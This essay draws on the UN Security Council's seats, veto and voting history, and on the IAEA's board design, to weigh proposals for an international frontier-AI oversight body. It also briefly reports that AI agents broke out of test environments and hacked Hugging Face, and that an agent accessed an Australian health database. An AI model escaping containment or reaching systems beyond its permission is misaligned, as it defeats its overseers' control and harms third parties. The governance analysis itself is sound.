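# What the UN Security Council's Design Teaches About International Bodies for AI Oversight

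## The Security Council and the AI bodies under discussion

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility within the UN for international peace and security. It has met since January 1946 and has fifteen members. The five permanent members are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN member states sit, chooses the ten elected members for two-year terms. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, including the large majority that had no vote on them. Any permanent member can veto nearly any such decision by voting against it.

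In 2026 the heads of several AI companies, and the prime minister of one of the Council's five permanent members, called for a new international arrangement to oversee frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Few of them described how such a body would make decisions. The Council has worked for eighty years under one possible design, in which a few powerful states hold special rights in a small body that decides for everyone. Its experience is useful to both supporters and critics of that design.

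### Seats and votes

Article 23 of the UN Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, names the permanent members of the Security Council. The government in Beijing took over the Chinese seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991, both without an amendment to the treaty, so the text still lists "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

Each year the General Assembly fills five of the ten elected seats by secret ballot. Even an unopposed candidate needs two-thirds of the states present and voting, which is 129 votes if all 193 take part. A member cannot be re-elected immediately after its term ends. Under Article 23, the Assembly should weigh a candidate's contribution to peace and to the UN's other purposes, as well as "equitable geographical distribution". Only the geographic criterion has become a fixed rule. In 1963, when the Assembly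 voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen, it also set each region's share of the elected seats. African and Asian states received five, which by custom they split into three for Africa and two for Asia.

| Regional group | Elected seats | Members in December 2026 (last year of term) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | Somalia (2026), Democratic Republic of the Congo (2027), Liberia (2027) |
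| Asia-Pacific | 2 | Pakistan (2026), Bahrain (2027) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | Panama (2026), Colombia (2027) |
| Western Europe and others | 2 | Denmark (2026), Greece (2026) |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | Latvia (2027) |

Article 27 gives each member one vote. All decisions need nine votes, and on non-procedural matters these must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". That phrase is the basis of the veto, a word that does not appear in the Charter. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need the votes of four elected members, and any seven members can block a draft without a veto by withholding their votes.

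Read literally, "concurring votes" would mean that all five permanent members have to vote yes, but the Council has never worked that way for long. According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, a permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it may abstain, and the draft then passes if it has nine votes. The International Court of Justice accepted this reading in 1971. Resolution 2504 of January 2020, on aid deliveries across the Syrian border, passed with only one permanent member, France, in favour and the other four abstaining. According to the website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a standard handbook, that was only the fourth such case and the first since 1973. Abstention lets a government record its disagreement without blocking the decision, and this option comes more from the Council's practice than from its founders' drafting.

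Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement, or under a parallel clause on regional bodies. The rule does not apply to Chapter VII, under which the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself.

The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so it matters which decisions count as procedural. Members disagreed about this in the early years, and in April 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of matters to treat as procedural, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* recounts. The list did not settle the disagreement, because a permanent member could treat the question of whether a matter was procedural as itself substantive. It could veto a decision that the matter was procedural and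 then veto the proposal, a manoeuvre known as the "double veto". Open disputes of this sort are now uncommon. Sievers and Daws counted 32 procedural votes at formal meetings between 2000 and August 2025, a little more than one a year.

Under Article 25, the members of the UN "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". This duty also binds the 178 members that do not sit on the Council at any given time. Under Article 31, such a state may join a discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers its interests "specially affected". The duty to obey covers only decisions, and much of what the Council adopts consists of appeals and recommendations. As a rough guide, drafters write "decides" when they mean to bind and "calls upon" when they do not. The Council relies on member states to carry out even its binding decisions. It has no customs officers to seize cargo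 and no courts to freeze accounts, so an arms embargo depends on member states' port authorities to enforce it.

### Effectiveness and legitimacy

Arguments about whether the Council is any good are mostly about its effectiveness and its legitimacy. A body is effective if it makes decisions within its mandate and those decisions change what states do. It is legitimate if governments and publics believe that it has the right to decide and should be obeyed, even by those who disagree.

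The first half of effectiveness is easy to count. Researchers use the public record to tally the resolutions the Council adopts, the drafts that are vetoed and the drafts that get fewer than nine votes. The tally leaves out drafts that diplomats never put forward because they know they would be vetoed. It also gives the yearly renewal of a quiet peacekeeping mission the same weight as a decision to stop a war.

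Compliance, the second half, takes more judgement. Researchers go through the demands in a resolution (withdraw troops, hand over suspects, stop buying weapons) and code whether the target met them, often with help from the expert panels that the Council appoints to track breaches of its sanctions. They then have to judge whether the target would have done the same without the resolution, since a government that observes a ceasefire because it has already won the war would also be coded as compliant. In one large study, the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars and officials, separated three aims of UN sanctions on particular people, firms or goods, which were to coerce the target into changing course, to constrain what it can do, and to signal disapproval. It reported in 2016 that sanctions succeeded at coercion in about one episode in ten and at constraint in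 somewhat more than one in four, so the same sanctions can be rated a failure or a moderate success depending on which aim the researcher scores.

Legitimacy in this sense depends on what people believe, so a body can be lawful, or fair by some philosopher's standard, and still lack it. To judge what governments believe, researchers look at what leaders say about the Council in the General Assembly's annual debate, how hard states campaign for a seat, and whether a government that plans to use force first tries to get the Council's authorisation. To judge what the public believes, they use surveys. The World Values Survey measures people's confidence in the UN in dozens of countries, and the Pew Research Center asks people whether they view it favourably.

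Government statements and surveys are both weaker evidence of the Council's legitimacy than they look. Governments praise and condemn the Council for political effect. The surveys mostly cover the UN as a whole, and many respondents could not name a single Council decision. Approval is also a poor measure, because it is easy to approve of a body whose last decision you liked. Legitimacy, as defined here, depends on whether people who lost the vote still think they should obey, and hardly any survey measures that directly.

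An international body can be effective without being seen as legitimate, or the reverse. Two leading AI states (those whose companies or agencies build frontier AI, at present chiefly the United States and China) could quickly agree on a rule and make their own companies follow it, but other governments might see no reason to regard it as binding on them. A forum open to every government could have more legitimacy but struggle to agree on rules or get them followed. Over time, effectiveness and legitimacy probably depend on each other, because a body that relies on states to carry out its decisions needs those states to think it has some right to make them.

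### What exists for AI

As of December 2026, no international body can block the release of a model, prevent a training run, or order a frontier AI developer to do anything else. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act sets duties for companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, but its authority is limited to that market. The UN has a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China has been promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. National institutes that test AI models have formed a network that works on common methods of measurement.

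National governments can restrict access to an AI model. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all "foreign persons" from its new model, Fable 5. Wright (2026) reports in *America First* that Anthropic had so little time to comply that it took Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, off the market, and brought Fable 5 back only after talks with the government. Lutnick's letter determined whether users around the world could have the model, and no other government took part in the decision. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies", along with the few states where those companies are based.

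### Who has asked for what

OpenAI has called for a global AI body several times, and its description of that body has changed. In May 2026, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, backed a US-led body with China as a member. Lehane compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked agency that inspects civilian nuclear sites, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested that it could be built by connecting the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

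Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the idea in more detail in a Financial Times op-ed at the start of July. Altman wanted "a US-led international forum" of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set safety standards, publish impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (Altman, 2026), the Arabic version of the op-ed, explains how membership would work. A country would join by following the forum's rules. Companies in that country would submit to regular audits and certification, and in return they would get dependable access to advanced AI systems. Altman suggests starting with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Altman argues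 that if the world fails to agree on standards, the only option left will be strict limits, perhaps with each state acting alone.

The plan relies mainly on offering states access to technology in return for taking part. This side payment appeals most to states that cannot build frontier AI themselves, and much less to China, which can. China was a member in Lehane's version; Altman's has no list of members, but the G7 includes three of the Council's permanent members and leaves out China and Russia. Altman does not say how the forum would vote, what American leadership would mean when members disagree, or who would judge whether the United States was keeping the rules. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and the computer scientist Wendy Hall point out that the op-ed never mentions the UN. Both served on the UN's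 earlier advisory body on AI, so they are hardly neutral, but their complaint is about legitimacy in the sense above, since most states would live under rules "with no voice in their making". They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which a coalition of willing states would start without waiting for Washington or Beijing. It would support common testing standards and incident reporting without licensing every model.

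In September, as the General Assembly gathered, OpenAI called for a US-led global coalition on AI safety (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). Two days later, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged UN member countries to cooperate on safety standards, according to an Associated Press story relayed by Slashdot (*OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

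Most of the detail in the proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concerns national law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up his position in July as an FAA for AI, meaning a federal agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body supervised by the federal government. Of the three company heads in that comparison, only Altman described an international institution.

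*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limits would include government power to block risky training and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei regards a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then get there first. The essay's timing is related to the change in Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

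In an essay earlier in the autumn, which he recalls in this one, Amodei asks the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls in place. He welcomes the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has since set up with China. The hotline links two governments and has no members to admit and nothing to vote on. If his approach prevailed, the first working international arrangement for frontier AI might well be of this kind, and the question of seats would come up only when a third state asked to join.

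Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, instead started with principles for many states, telling a parliamentary committee on 30 November that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact". The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check on developers. The public should have grounds for confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is to publish proposed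 international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

Burnham's compact has the broadest starting membership of these government and company plans, since the G20 includes all five permanent members of the Security Council along with India, Brazil, South Africa and others. It also has the least institutional structure, with no body to apply the guardrails, no voting rule and no penalty in the announcement. The G20 works by consensus, so in practice every member could hold up the text, and most of the world's states would still be left out.

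Anyone drafting or evaluating a charter for an AI oversight body must first decide what the body is for and whether the Security Council is a fair comparison. They must then decide which states hold seats by right, who can block which decisions, and how much power each seat carries. Finally, they must decide how to design the rotating seats, guard against vote buying, give states that do not build frontier AI a real say, and allow all of this to be changed later.

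## Decide what the body is for and whether the Council is a fair comparison

Drafters should decide what the body will do before they decide who sits on it, because its job determines whose consent it needs. Few governments will mind being outvoted on a panel that publishes an annual report. But a body that can stop a training run needs the agreement of the state where the run takes place, and that state will want a way to block decisions it cannot accept.

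Most current proposals combine several jobs. When company heads briefed the Security Council in September 2026, Altman asked for common standards and fast incident reporting. Amodei asked for narrow bans that all countries could support, along with shared evaluation and verification systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for licensing frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). These requests need very different amounts of consent.

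### Five possible jobs

| Job | How binding | What leading AI states must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Not binding | Very little, though the work goes better if they share data |
| Set standards | Advisory, unless a treaty or a market rule adopts them | A common text, which they may be free to opt out of |
| Inspect or certify | Binding on states that sign up | Outsiders in their laboratories and data centres |
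| License or halt training | Binding on developers, through their governments | An outside body with the last word on their own companies |
| Punish breaches | Binding on every state that must apply the penalty | Costs to their own trade, and the risk of becoming the target |

The UN already has a body to assess the science of AI. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and write an annual report for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The panel can publish its findings without government approval. In September 2026 it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The panel's evidence is limited because much of what matters happens inside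 companies that choose what to disclose.

For standards, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a useful precedent. Two-thirds of its governing council can adopt a standard, and a state that will not apply it notifies ICAO of the difference. States have a reason not to opt out, because other states may refuse to recognise aircraft certificates that fall below the minimum. An AI standards body could work in much the same way, except that states that opt out would risk losing access to markets instead of airports.

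Inspection is harder to borrow from other international bodies. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements that each state signs. The Council's five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. The system can work despite this exemption because its main purpose is to stop other states from building a bomb. The AI systems that most need inspection are in the leading AI states, so an AI inspectorate that gave those states the same exemption would have little to inspect.

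No international body licenses a technology inside a major power's territory. The nearest equivalent, the International Seabed Authority, issues contracts for mining the ocean floor beyond any state's jurisdiction. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance and rejected it. China would probably see a licensing scheme that locked in the current ranking of AI developers the same way.

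A body that punishes breaches could ask the Security Council for sanctions, or its members could penalise each other by withholding chips or market access. The second route avoids the veto, but only a few states control the supply of advanced chips. Those states could penalise a small state much more easily than it could penalise them.

### How the job shapes the voting rule

Blake and Payton (*Balancing design objectives*, 2015) collected the founding voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created since 1944. About 45% used majority rule, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting, in which some states cast more votes than others. Smaller organisations and those dealing with security were more likely to choose unanimity. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference.

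These figures show little about small executive bodies that decide on behalf of a larger membership, as the Security Council does, because the researchers coded the organ in which all members sit.

Majority rule in international bodies has its roots in the technical unions of the nineteenth century. Their authority was narrow, and the experts who ran them were more willing than diplomats to accept being outvoted, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). The overview is a rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, but its account of the unions follows a 1980 law article by Stephen Zamora.

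*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) explains the choice of voting rule as a trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they rise with the number of states that must agree. Exploitation costs are the losses suffered by outvoted states, and they fall as that number rises. If each member independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, two members would both accept it 81% of the time. Fifteen members would all accept it only about 21% of the time, though at least nine of them would almost always do so. Real governments bargain and amend proposals, so the actual odds are better, but the arithmetic helps explain why unanimity suits small bodies.

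The other argument for unanimity is that states may not obey a vote they lose. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006) assumes that no outside authority can force them to, so the voting rule must leave every member willing to comply. Unanimity is then the best rule across a wide range of cases, and majority rule becomes workable when members' interests are more alike. The United States and China would each have to enforce any limit on AI training against their own companies, so if either country lost a vote, it would be hard to get its developers to change what they do.

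Unanimity also lets one member hold up everyone else. In March 2011 Turkey used it to block NATO's operational planning over Libya while France and others were already bombing. Forethought's overview cites a survey in which people who work in international organisations rated them worse at solving problems when decisions required consensus.

Formal rules only partly describe how international organisations make decisions. These organisations increasingly decide by consensus, and Gould (2016) weighs six competing explanations for the trend. Formal rules still influence consensus negotiations, because a government that knows it would lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

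A charter can set different voting rules for different jobs. The European Union requires unanimity on tax and security but uses a qualified majority for most other laws. An AI body could adopt testing methods by majority and reserve a stricter rule for stopping a training run. If drafters give the whole body one rule, they will probably choose one strict enough for its most sensitive job, which will slow routine technical work.

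### Whether the Security Council could do the job itself

The Council has the legal power to act on AI. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it determines whether there is a "threat to the peace", a term the Charter leaves undefined. Once it finds one, it can impose measures that bind every state. It has applied the term well beyond wars between states, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security. Nothing in the text would stop it from saying the same of an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. It also created inspectorates for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, although Iraq had just been defeated and was in no position to refuse.

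The Council has also made general law. In early 2004 it became public that a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology. No treaty adequately covered private groups that sought weapons of mass destruction, and a new one would have taken years. On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every UN member to refuse help to such groups, pass and enforce laws against them, and control related materials. Most binding resolutions deal with a particular country or conflict, but Resolution 1540, like Resolution 1373 on terrorism in 2001, applies to all states with no end date. Many lawyers describe both as legislation.

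That was controversial. The permanent members had discussed the text among themselves for months before the elected members saw it. India, which was not on the Council, and Pakistan, then an elected member, questioned whether fifteen governments could legislate for the rest. The sponsors held an open debate and dropped a reference to intercepting shipments, which China had opposed. Pakistan then voted in favour. More than 180 states have since reported to the committee that oversees the resolution, but reporting takes little effort. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining them, and the committee mostly assists states that fall short.

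A similar resolution on AI could require every state to outlaw the private use of AI to make biological weapons, which is close to one of Amodei's narrow bans. Resolution 1540 already forbids states from helping private groups get such weapons, whatever tools those groups use. But the resolution would be a poor model for controlling frontier training. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which would probably leave out a company that trains with its government's permission. The permanent members could all vote for Resolution 1540 largely because it restrained people other than themselves.

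The Council has discussed AI often since 2023:

| Date | Meeting |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | First formal meeting on AI, convened by the United Kingdom |
| December 2023 | Informal meeting on hate speech and disinformation, organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates |
| 19 December 2024 | High-level briefing convened by the United States |
| 4 April 2025 | Informal meeting on safe and inclusive AI, organised by Greece, France and South Korea |
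| 24 September 2025 | Open debate convened by South Korea |
| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts |
| 23 September 2026 | Ministerial briefing on frontier AI, convened by France |

These meetings have produced little in writing. In October 2024 the Council agreed a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, on science and technology in general. Such a statement needs every member's assent but is not a resolution. In it, the Council promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. Only four members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a statement specifically on AI on 31 December 2025, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Even on counter-terrorism, members held reportedly tense talks about the technology wording of a statement they were due to adopt on 11 September 2026, according to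 Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

The briefing on 23 September was the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The four briefers, Altman among them, agreed that fast progress was creating risks and regulatory problems. The permanent members disagreed about how to respond. France wanted common rules within the UN and a global mechanism to govern AI. Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump was harsher that week, as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight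 within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

Any one of the permanent members could veto a binding resolution, so the Council is unlikely to become the AI oversight body while these positions hold. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University reaches a similar conclusion in *Aware but Unwired*. The permanent members lack the consensus to create even a subsidiary body on AI, and no one has worked out which AI risks would meet the Article 39 threshold. The Center recommends smaller steps, such as regular briefings and having sanctions monitors look for violations involving AI. It also argues that repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates helps form customary law. That seems optimistic for frontier AI, because customary law also depends on what states do, and one of the two leading AI states rejects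 the premise.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres seems to expect the main work to happen outside the Security Council. He told the Council on 24 November that states should agree common baselines for frontier systems and work towards "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He asked them to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created.

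### How far the comparison holds

Even if the Council does a different job from an AI oversight body, its record may still help in designing one, because the politics are similar. The Charter gave special rights to the states whose armies would have to enforce the Council's decisions. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few states, and a rule that the United States and China both ignored would cover very little of it. Other states face risks from AI systems they do not control. On the day of the September briefing, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Both the Council and an AI body have to keep the strongest states as members without losing the consent of the others.

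An obvious difference is that companies, not governments, build frontier AI. Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Governments can still control companies on their territory, as the US Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A bigger problem is that a government may learn of a new AI capability only when the developer reports it, whereas a general staff knows what weapons its army has.

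The ranking of developers can also change within months. This is less of a problem because states would hold the seats, and the United States and China have stayed ahead even as the ranking of their companies changed. It is still a good reason not to name companies, or a fixed list of capable states, in a treaty that is hard to amend.

The pace and type of decisions are a more serious difference. The Council adopted 46 resolutions in 2024, many of them renewals of existing mandates. A licensing body would have to judge technical evidence on many models, often within weeks. The Council did something similar under the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian goods from 1996 to 2003. A Council committee reviewed the contracts, and any of its fifteen members could put one on hold. The United States in particular held up goods worth billions of dollars because it feared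 they had military uses. In May 2002 the Council reversed the procedure, so that goods could go ahead unless they appeared on a special review list. This experience is a reason not to have political delegates clear individual technical cases.

The last difference concerns what inspectors can count. Nuclear controls rely on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, which is scarce and hard to make. Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that AI has nothing comparable. In Hatz's review, they point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect and changes quickly, and that private firms do most of the development. They add that governments have had no shared shock like Hiroshima to convince them of the danger, and that the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement.

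Some defenders propose controlling advanced chips in place of fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz covers, argue that governments can control chips because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to find because they emit no radiation, and that anyone can run a trained model once its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, have leaked. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a given capability needs, so a threshold defined in chips would need frequent revision. Baker, in another of the reviewed studies, is more hopeful, arguing that verification could become as manageable as it was for nuclear arms control if states start early and concentrate on hardware.

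Hatz defends the nuclear analogy by arguing that it does not depend on close similarity. On this view, it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic competition, warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and an easier way to discuss ambitious proposals. This is fair, but it is a better reason to study nuclear history than to copy nuclear institutions. Hatz also selected works that draw on the nuclear domain to make recommendations for AI, so it is not surprising that their writers found the comparison useful.

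The Security Council's record is most relevant to halting training and punishing breaches, where a few governments must agree to act against their own interests or each other's. ICAO and the scientific panels are better models for assessing evidence and writing standards. A charter that gave those jobs to a council of great powers would add a veto where none is needed.

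## Choose which states sit by right

A charter can guarantee some states a seat by naming them, as the UN Charter does, or by setting a test and seating whichever states pass it. Naming them settles who holds these seats when the charter is signed. A test lets the membership change as the world does, but somebody has to apply it, and the states that fail will complain.

### How five states came to be named

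The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, also named its great powers. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) recounts that the plan gave permanent seats on the League's Council to the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The US Senate kept the United States out, and Japan and Italy later left. Germany and the Soviet Union also gained permanent seats later, but Germany left in 1933 and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. By the end of that year, only Britain and France still held permanent seats.

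President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the next organisation to rest on "Four Policemen": the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Stalin thought only the three strongest Allies deserved a place, but he accepted China because the Americans insisted and France because the British did, according to *De como o Brasil quase se tornou membro permanente* (Garcia, 2011), an archival study by a Brazilian diplomat. Churchill wanted France as a buffer against Germany or the Soviet Union, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* He also seems to have wanted a second European power to balance American influence.

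American, British and Soviet diplomats settled the list of permanent members at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in August and September 1944. State Department minutes of 28 August, reproduced in TimeGhost's *America at war! (1941–)*, record that the Americans had first planned four permanent seats and then added France. The Allies had liberated Paris three days earlier but had not yet recognised a French government, so the delegates agreed to hold France's seat open. The published proposals, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Dumbarton Oaks*, list four states "and, in due course, France". The Allies recognised Charles de Gaulle's government that October. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* calls the French seat highly contingent and reports that France had to be talked into accepting it. The note rests on about twenty hours of reading, but the minutes support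 its claim that the seat was contingent.

Brazil came close to getting a sixth permanent seat. Roosevelt liked the idea of a trusted power in each region, and Brazil had joined the war on the Allied side in 1942. Nobody consulted the Brazilians. At the 28 August meeting, Edward Stettinius, the US Under Secretary of State, mentioned a possible seat for Latin America. When the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, asked which country he meant, an American adviser said Brazil. The British and Soviet delegations both wanted to stop at five.

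Within three days the American delegation had turned against the idea as well. Its members argued that Brazil was not a great power, that its military capacity was doubtful, and that other regions would demand permanent seats too. A sixth permanent seat would also require another elected seat to keep the elected members in the majority. That would bring the council to thirteen members, a number the delegates thought Roosevelt would refuse as unlucky. Garcia points out that most of the serious objections applied equally to China and France in 1944.

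Roosevelt yielded, though he called Brazil "a card up his sleeve" and said he might one day propose a permanent seat for a Muslim country. On 3 September Stettinius withdrew the request and asked instead for a clause allowing more permanent seats in future. He told his superior that day, in *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations*, that the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, hoped no such clause would be necessary and said a sixth member could always be added later by amendment. Gromyko also opposed the clause. No amendment has added a permanent seat in the eight decades since.

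The Brazilian government was divided. Most members of a panel it convened in October 1944 opposed asking for a permanent seat, because of the cost and because they expected a humiliating refusal. Some remembered 1926, when Brazil failed to win a permanent seat on the League of Nations Council and left the League. President Getúlio Vargas still wanted a seat, so Brazil asked for a permanent seat for Latin America in general, trusting the United States to make sure Brazil filled it. Brazil lost its strongest supporter in Washington when Roosevelt died in April 1945, and it withdrew the proposal in San Francisco on 14 May.

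In December 1944 Stettinius told the Brazilians that an important factor in choosing the five permanent members was what each could contribute to enforcing peace anywhere in the world, including the Far East. China, half occupied by Japan, and France, only just liberated, could contribute little. Both owed their seats to a powerful sponsor, and the justification came afterwards. An AI charter that names its members will probably also reflect who drafts it.

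### What happened to the named seats

Giving a state a permanent seat does not settle which government represents it. James notes that Mao Zedong supported the Dumbarton Oaks plan even though it gave China's seat to his enemy, Chiang Kai-shek. After Mao's Communists won the civil war in 1949, Chiang's government kept the seat from Taiwan for another 22 years. The Soviet Union boycotted the Council over this in 1950, so it was not there to veto the resolutions that sent UN forces to defend South Korea.

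On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted by 76 to 35 to recognise the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative. The United States had tried to require a two-thirds majority but lost that vote by 59 to 55, so an ordinary majority was enough to decide which government would hold one of the Security Council's five permanent seats. No permanent member had a veto, because the Assembly was only deciding who represented an existing member.

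Russia took over the Soviet Union's permanent seat in less than a week. In December 1991 Boris Yeltsin wrote to the UN Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, with the support of the other former republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States. No government objected at the time, and there was no vote. Ukraine has challenged the legality of the succession since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, without effect.

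The list of permanent members is also out of date. Germany and Japan were enemies in 1945, and the Charter still contains clauses about "enemy" states. Together they are now assessed for about 12.6% of the UN's regular budget, more than Britain, France and Russia combined. India signed the Charter while still under British rule and is now the world's most populous country. Four African states took part in the San Francisco conference. Africa now has 54 UN members but no permanent seat, although African conflicts take up much of the Security Council's agenda. Critics cited by the Council on Foreign Relations say the choice of members undermines the Security Council's legitimacy, and several of the excluded states have campaigned for decades to change it.

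In return, the UN has never had to argue about which five states qualify, and no permanent member has ever left. The League also named its great powers and lost most of them, so naming alone cannot explain why the five stayed in the UN, and the veto probably did more to keep them there.

### Seats won by meeting a test

The founders of the IAEA, which began work in 1957, wanted the main nuclear states on its governing board without writing their names into a treaty. The Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen hold seats because of their nuclear capability and 22 win election, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe in a study of what AI agreements could learn from arms control. Article VI of the IAEA's Statute sets out the procedure:

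1. At least sixty days before the agency's annual General Conference, the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", meaning chiefly uranium.
2. The Board then checks eight world regions. Where a region has no state among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice this brings in one state each from Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific, which makes thirteen.
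3. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, with a quota for each region. These members cannot immediately hold the same kind of seat again.
4. Designated members serve for one year, but the Board can designate them again without limit, and it usually does.

The Statute does not define "most advanced", and the Board does not publish a score. The chair consults governments and proposes a list, which the Board normally accepts. This vagueness and the regional rule produce some odd results. Australia has no nuclear power station but holds a designated seat as a uranium producer in a region with few rivals. South Korea runs about 26 reactors but has to stand for election, because Japan and China already represent its region among the top ten.

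The most serious dispute came in 1977, when the Board designated Egypt instead of South Africa because other governments objected to apartheid. South Africa was the most advanced nuclear state on its continent, with a uranium industry and an enrichment programme, and it was secretly working towards a bomb. It returned to the seat in 1995, after majority rule began. Many would defend the 1977 decision, but it had nothing to do with nuclear technology, and it shows that a majority of the outgoing Board can overrule the test.

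The IAEA has more often responded to new claimants by adding seats than by replacing sitting members. Its original Statute gave five states designated seats on a worldwide basis. After Italy and West Germany pressed for secure places, an amendment that took effect in 1973 raised the number to nine. Another raised it to ten in 1989 to accommodate China. Governments found it easier to enlarge the group than to tell a sitting member that it no longer qualified.

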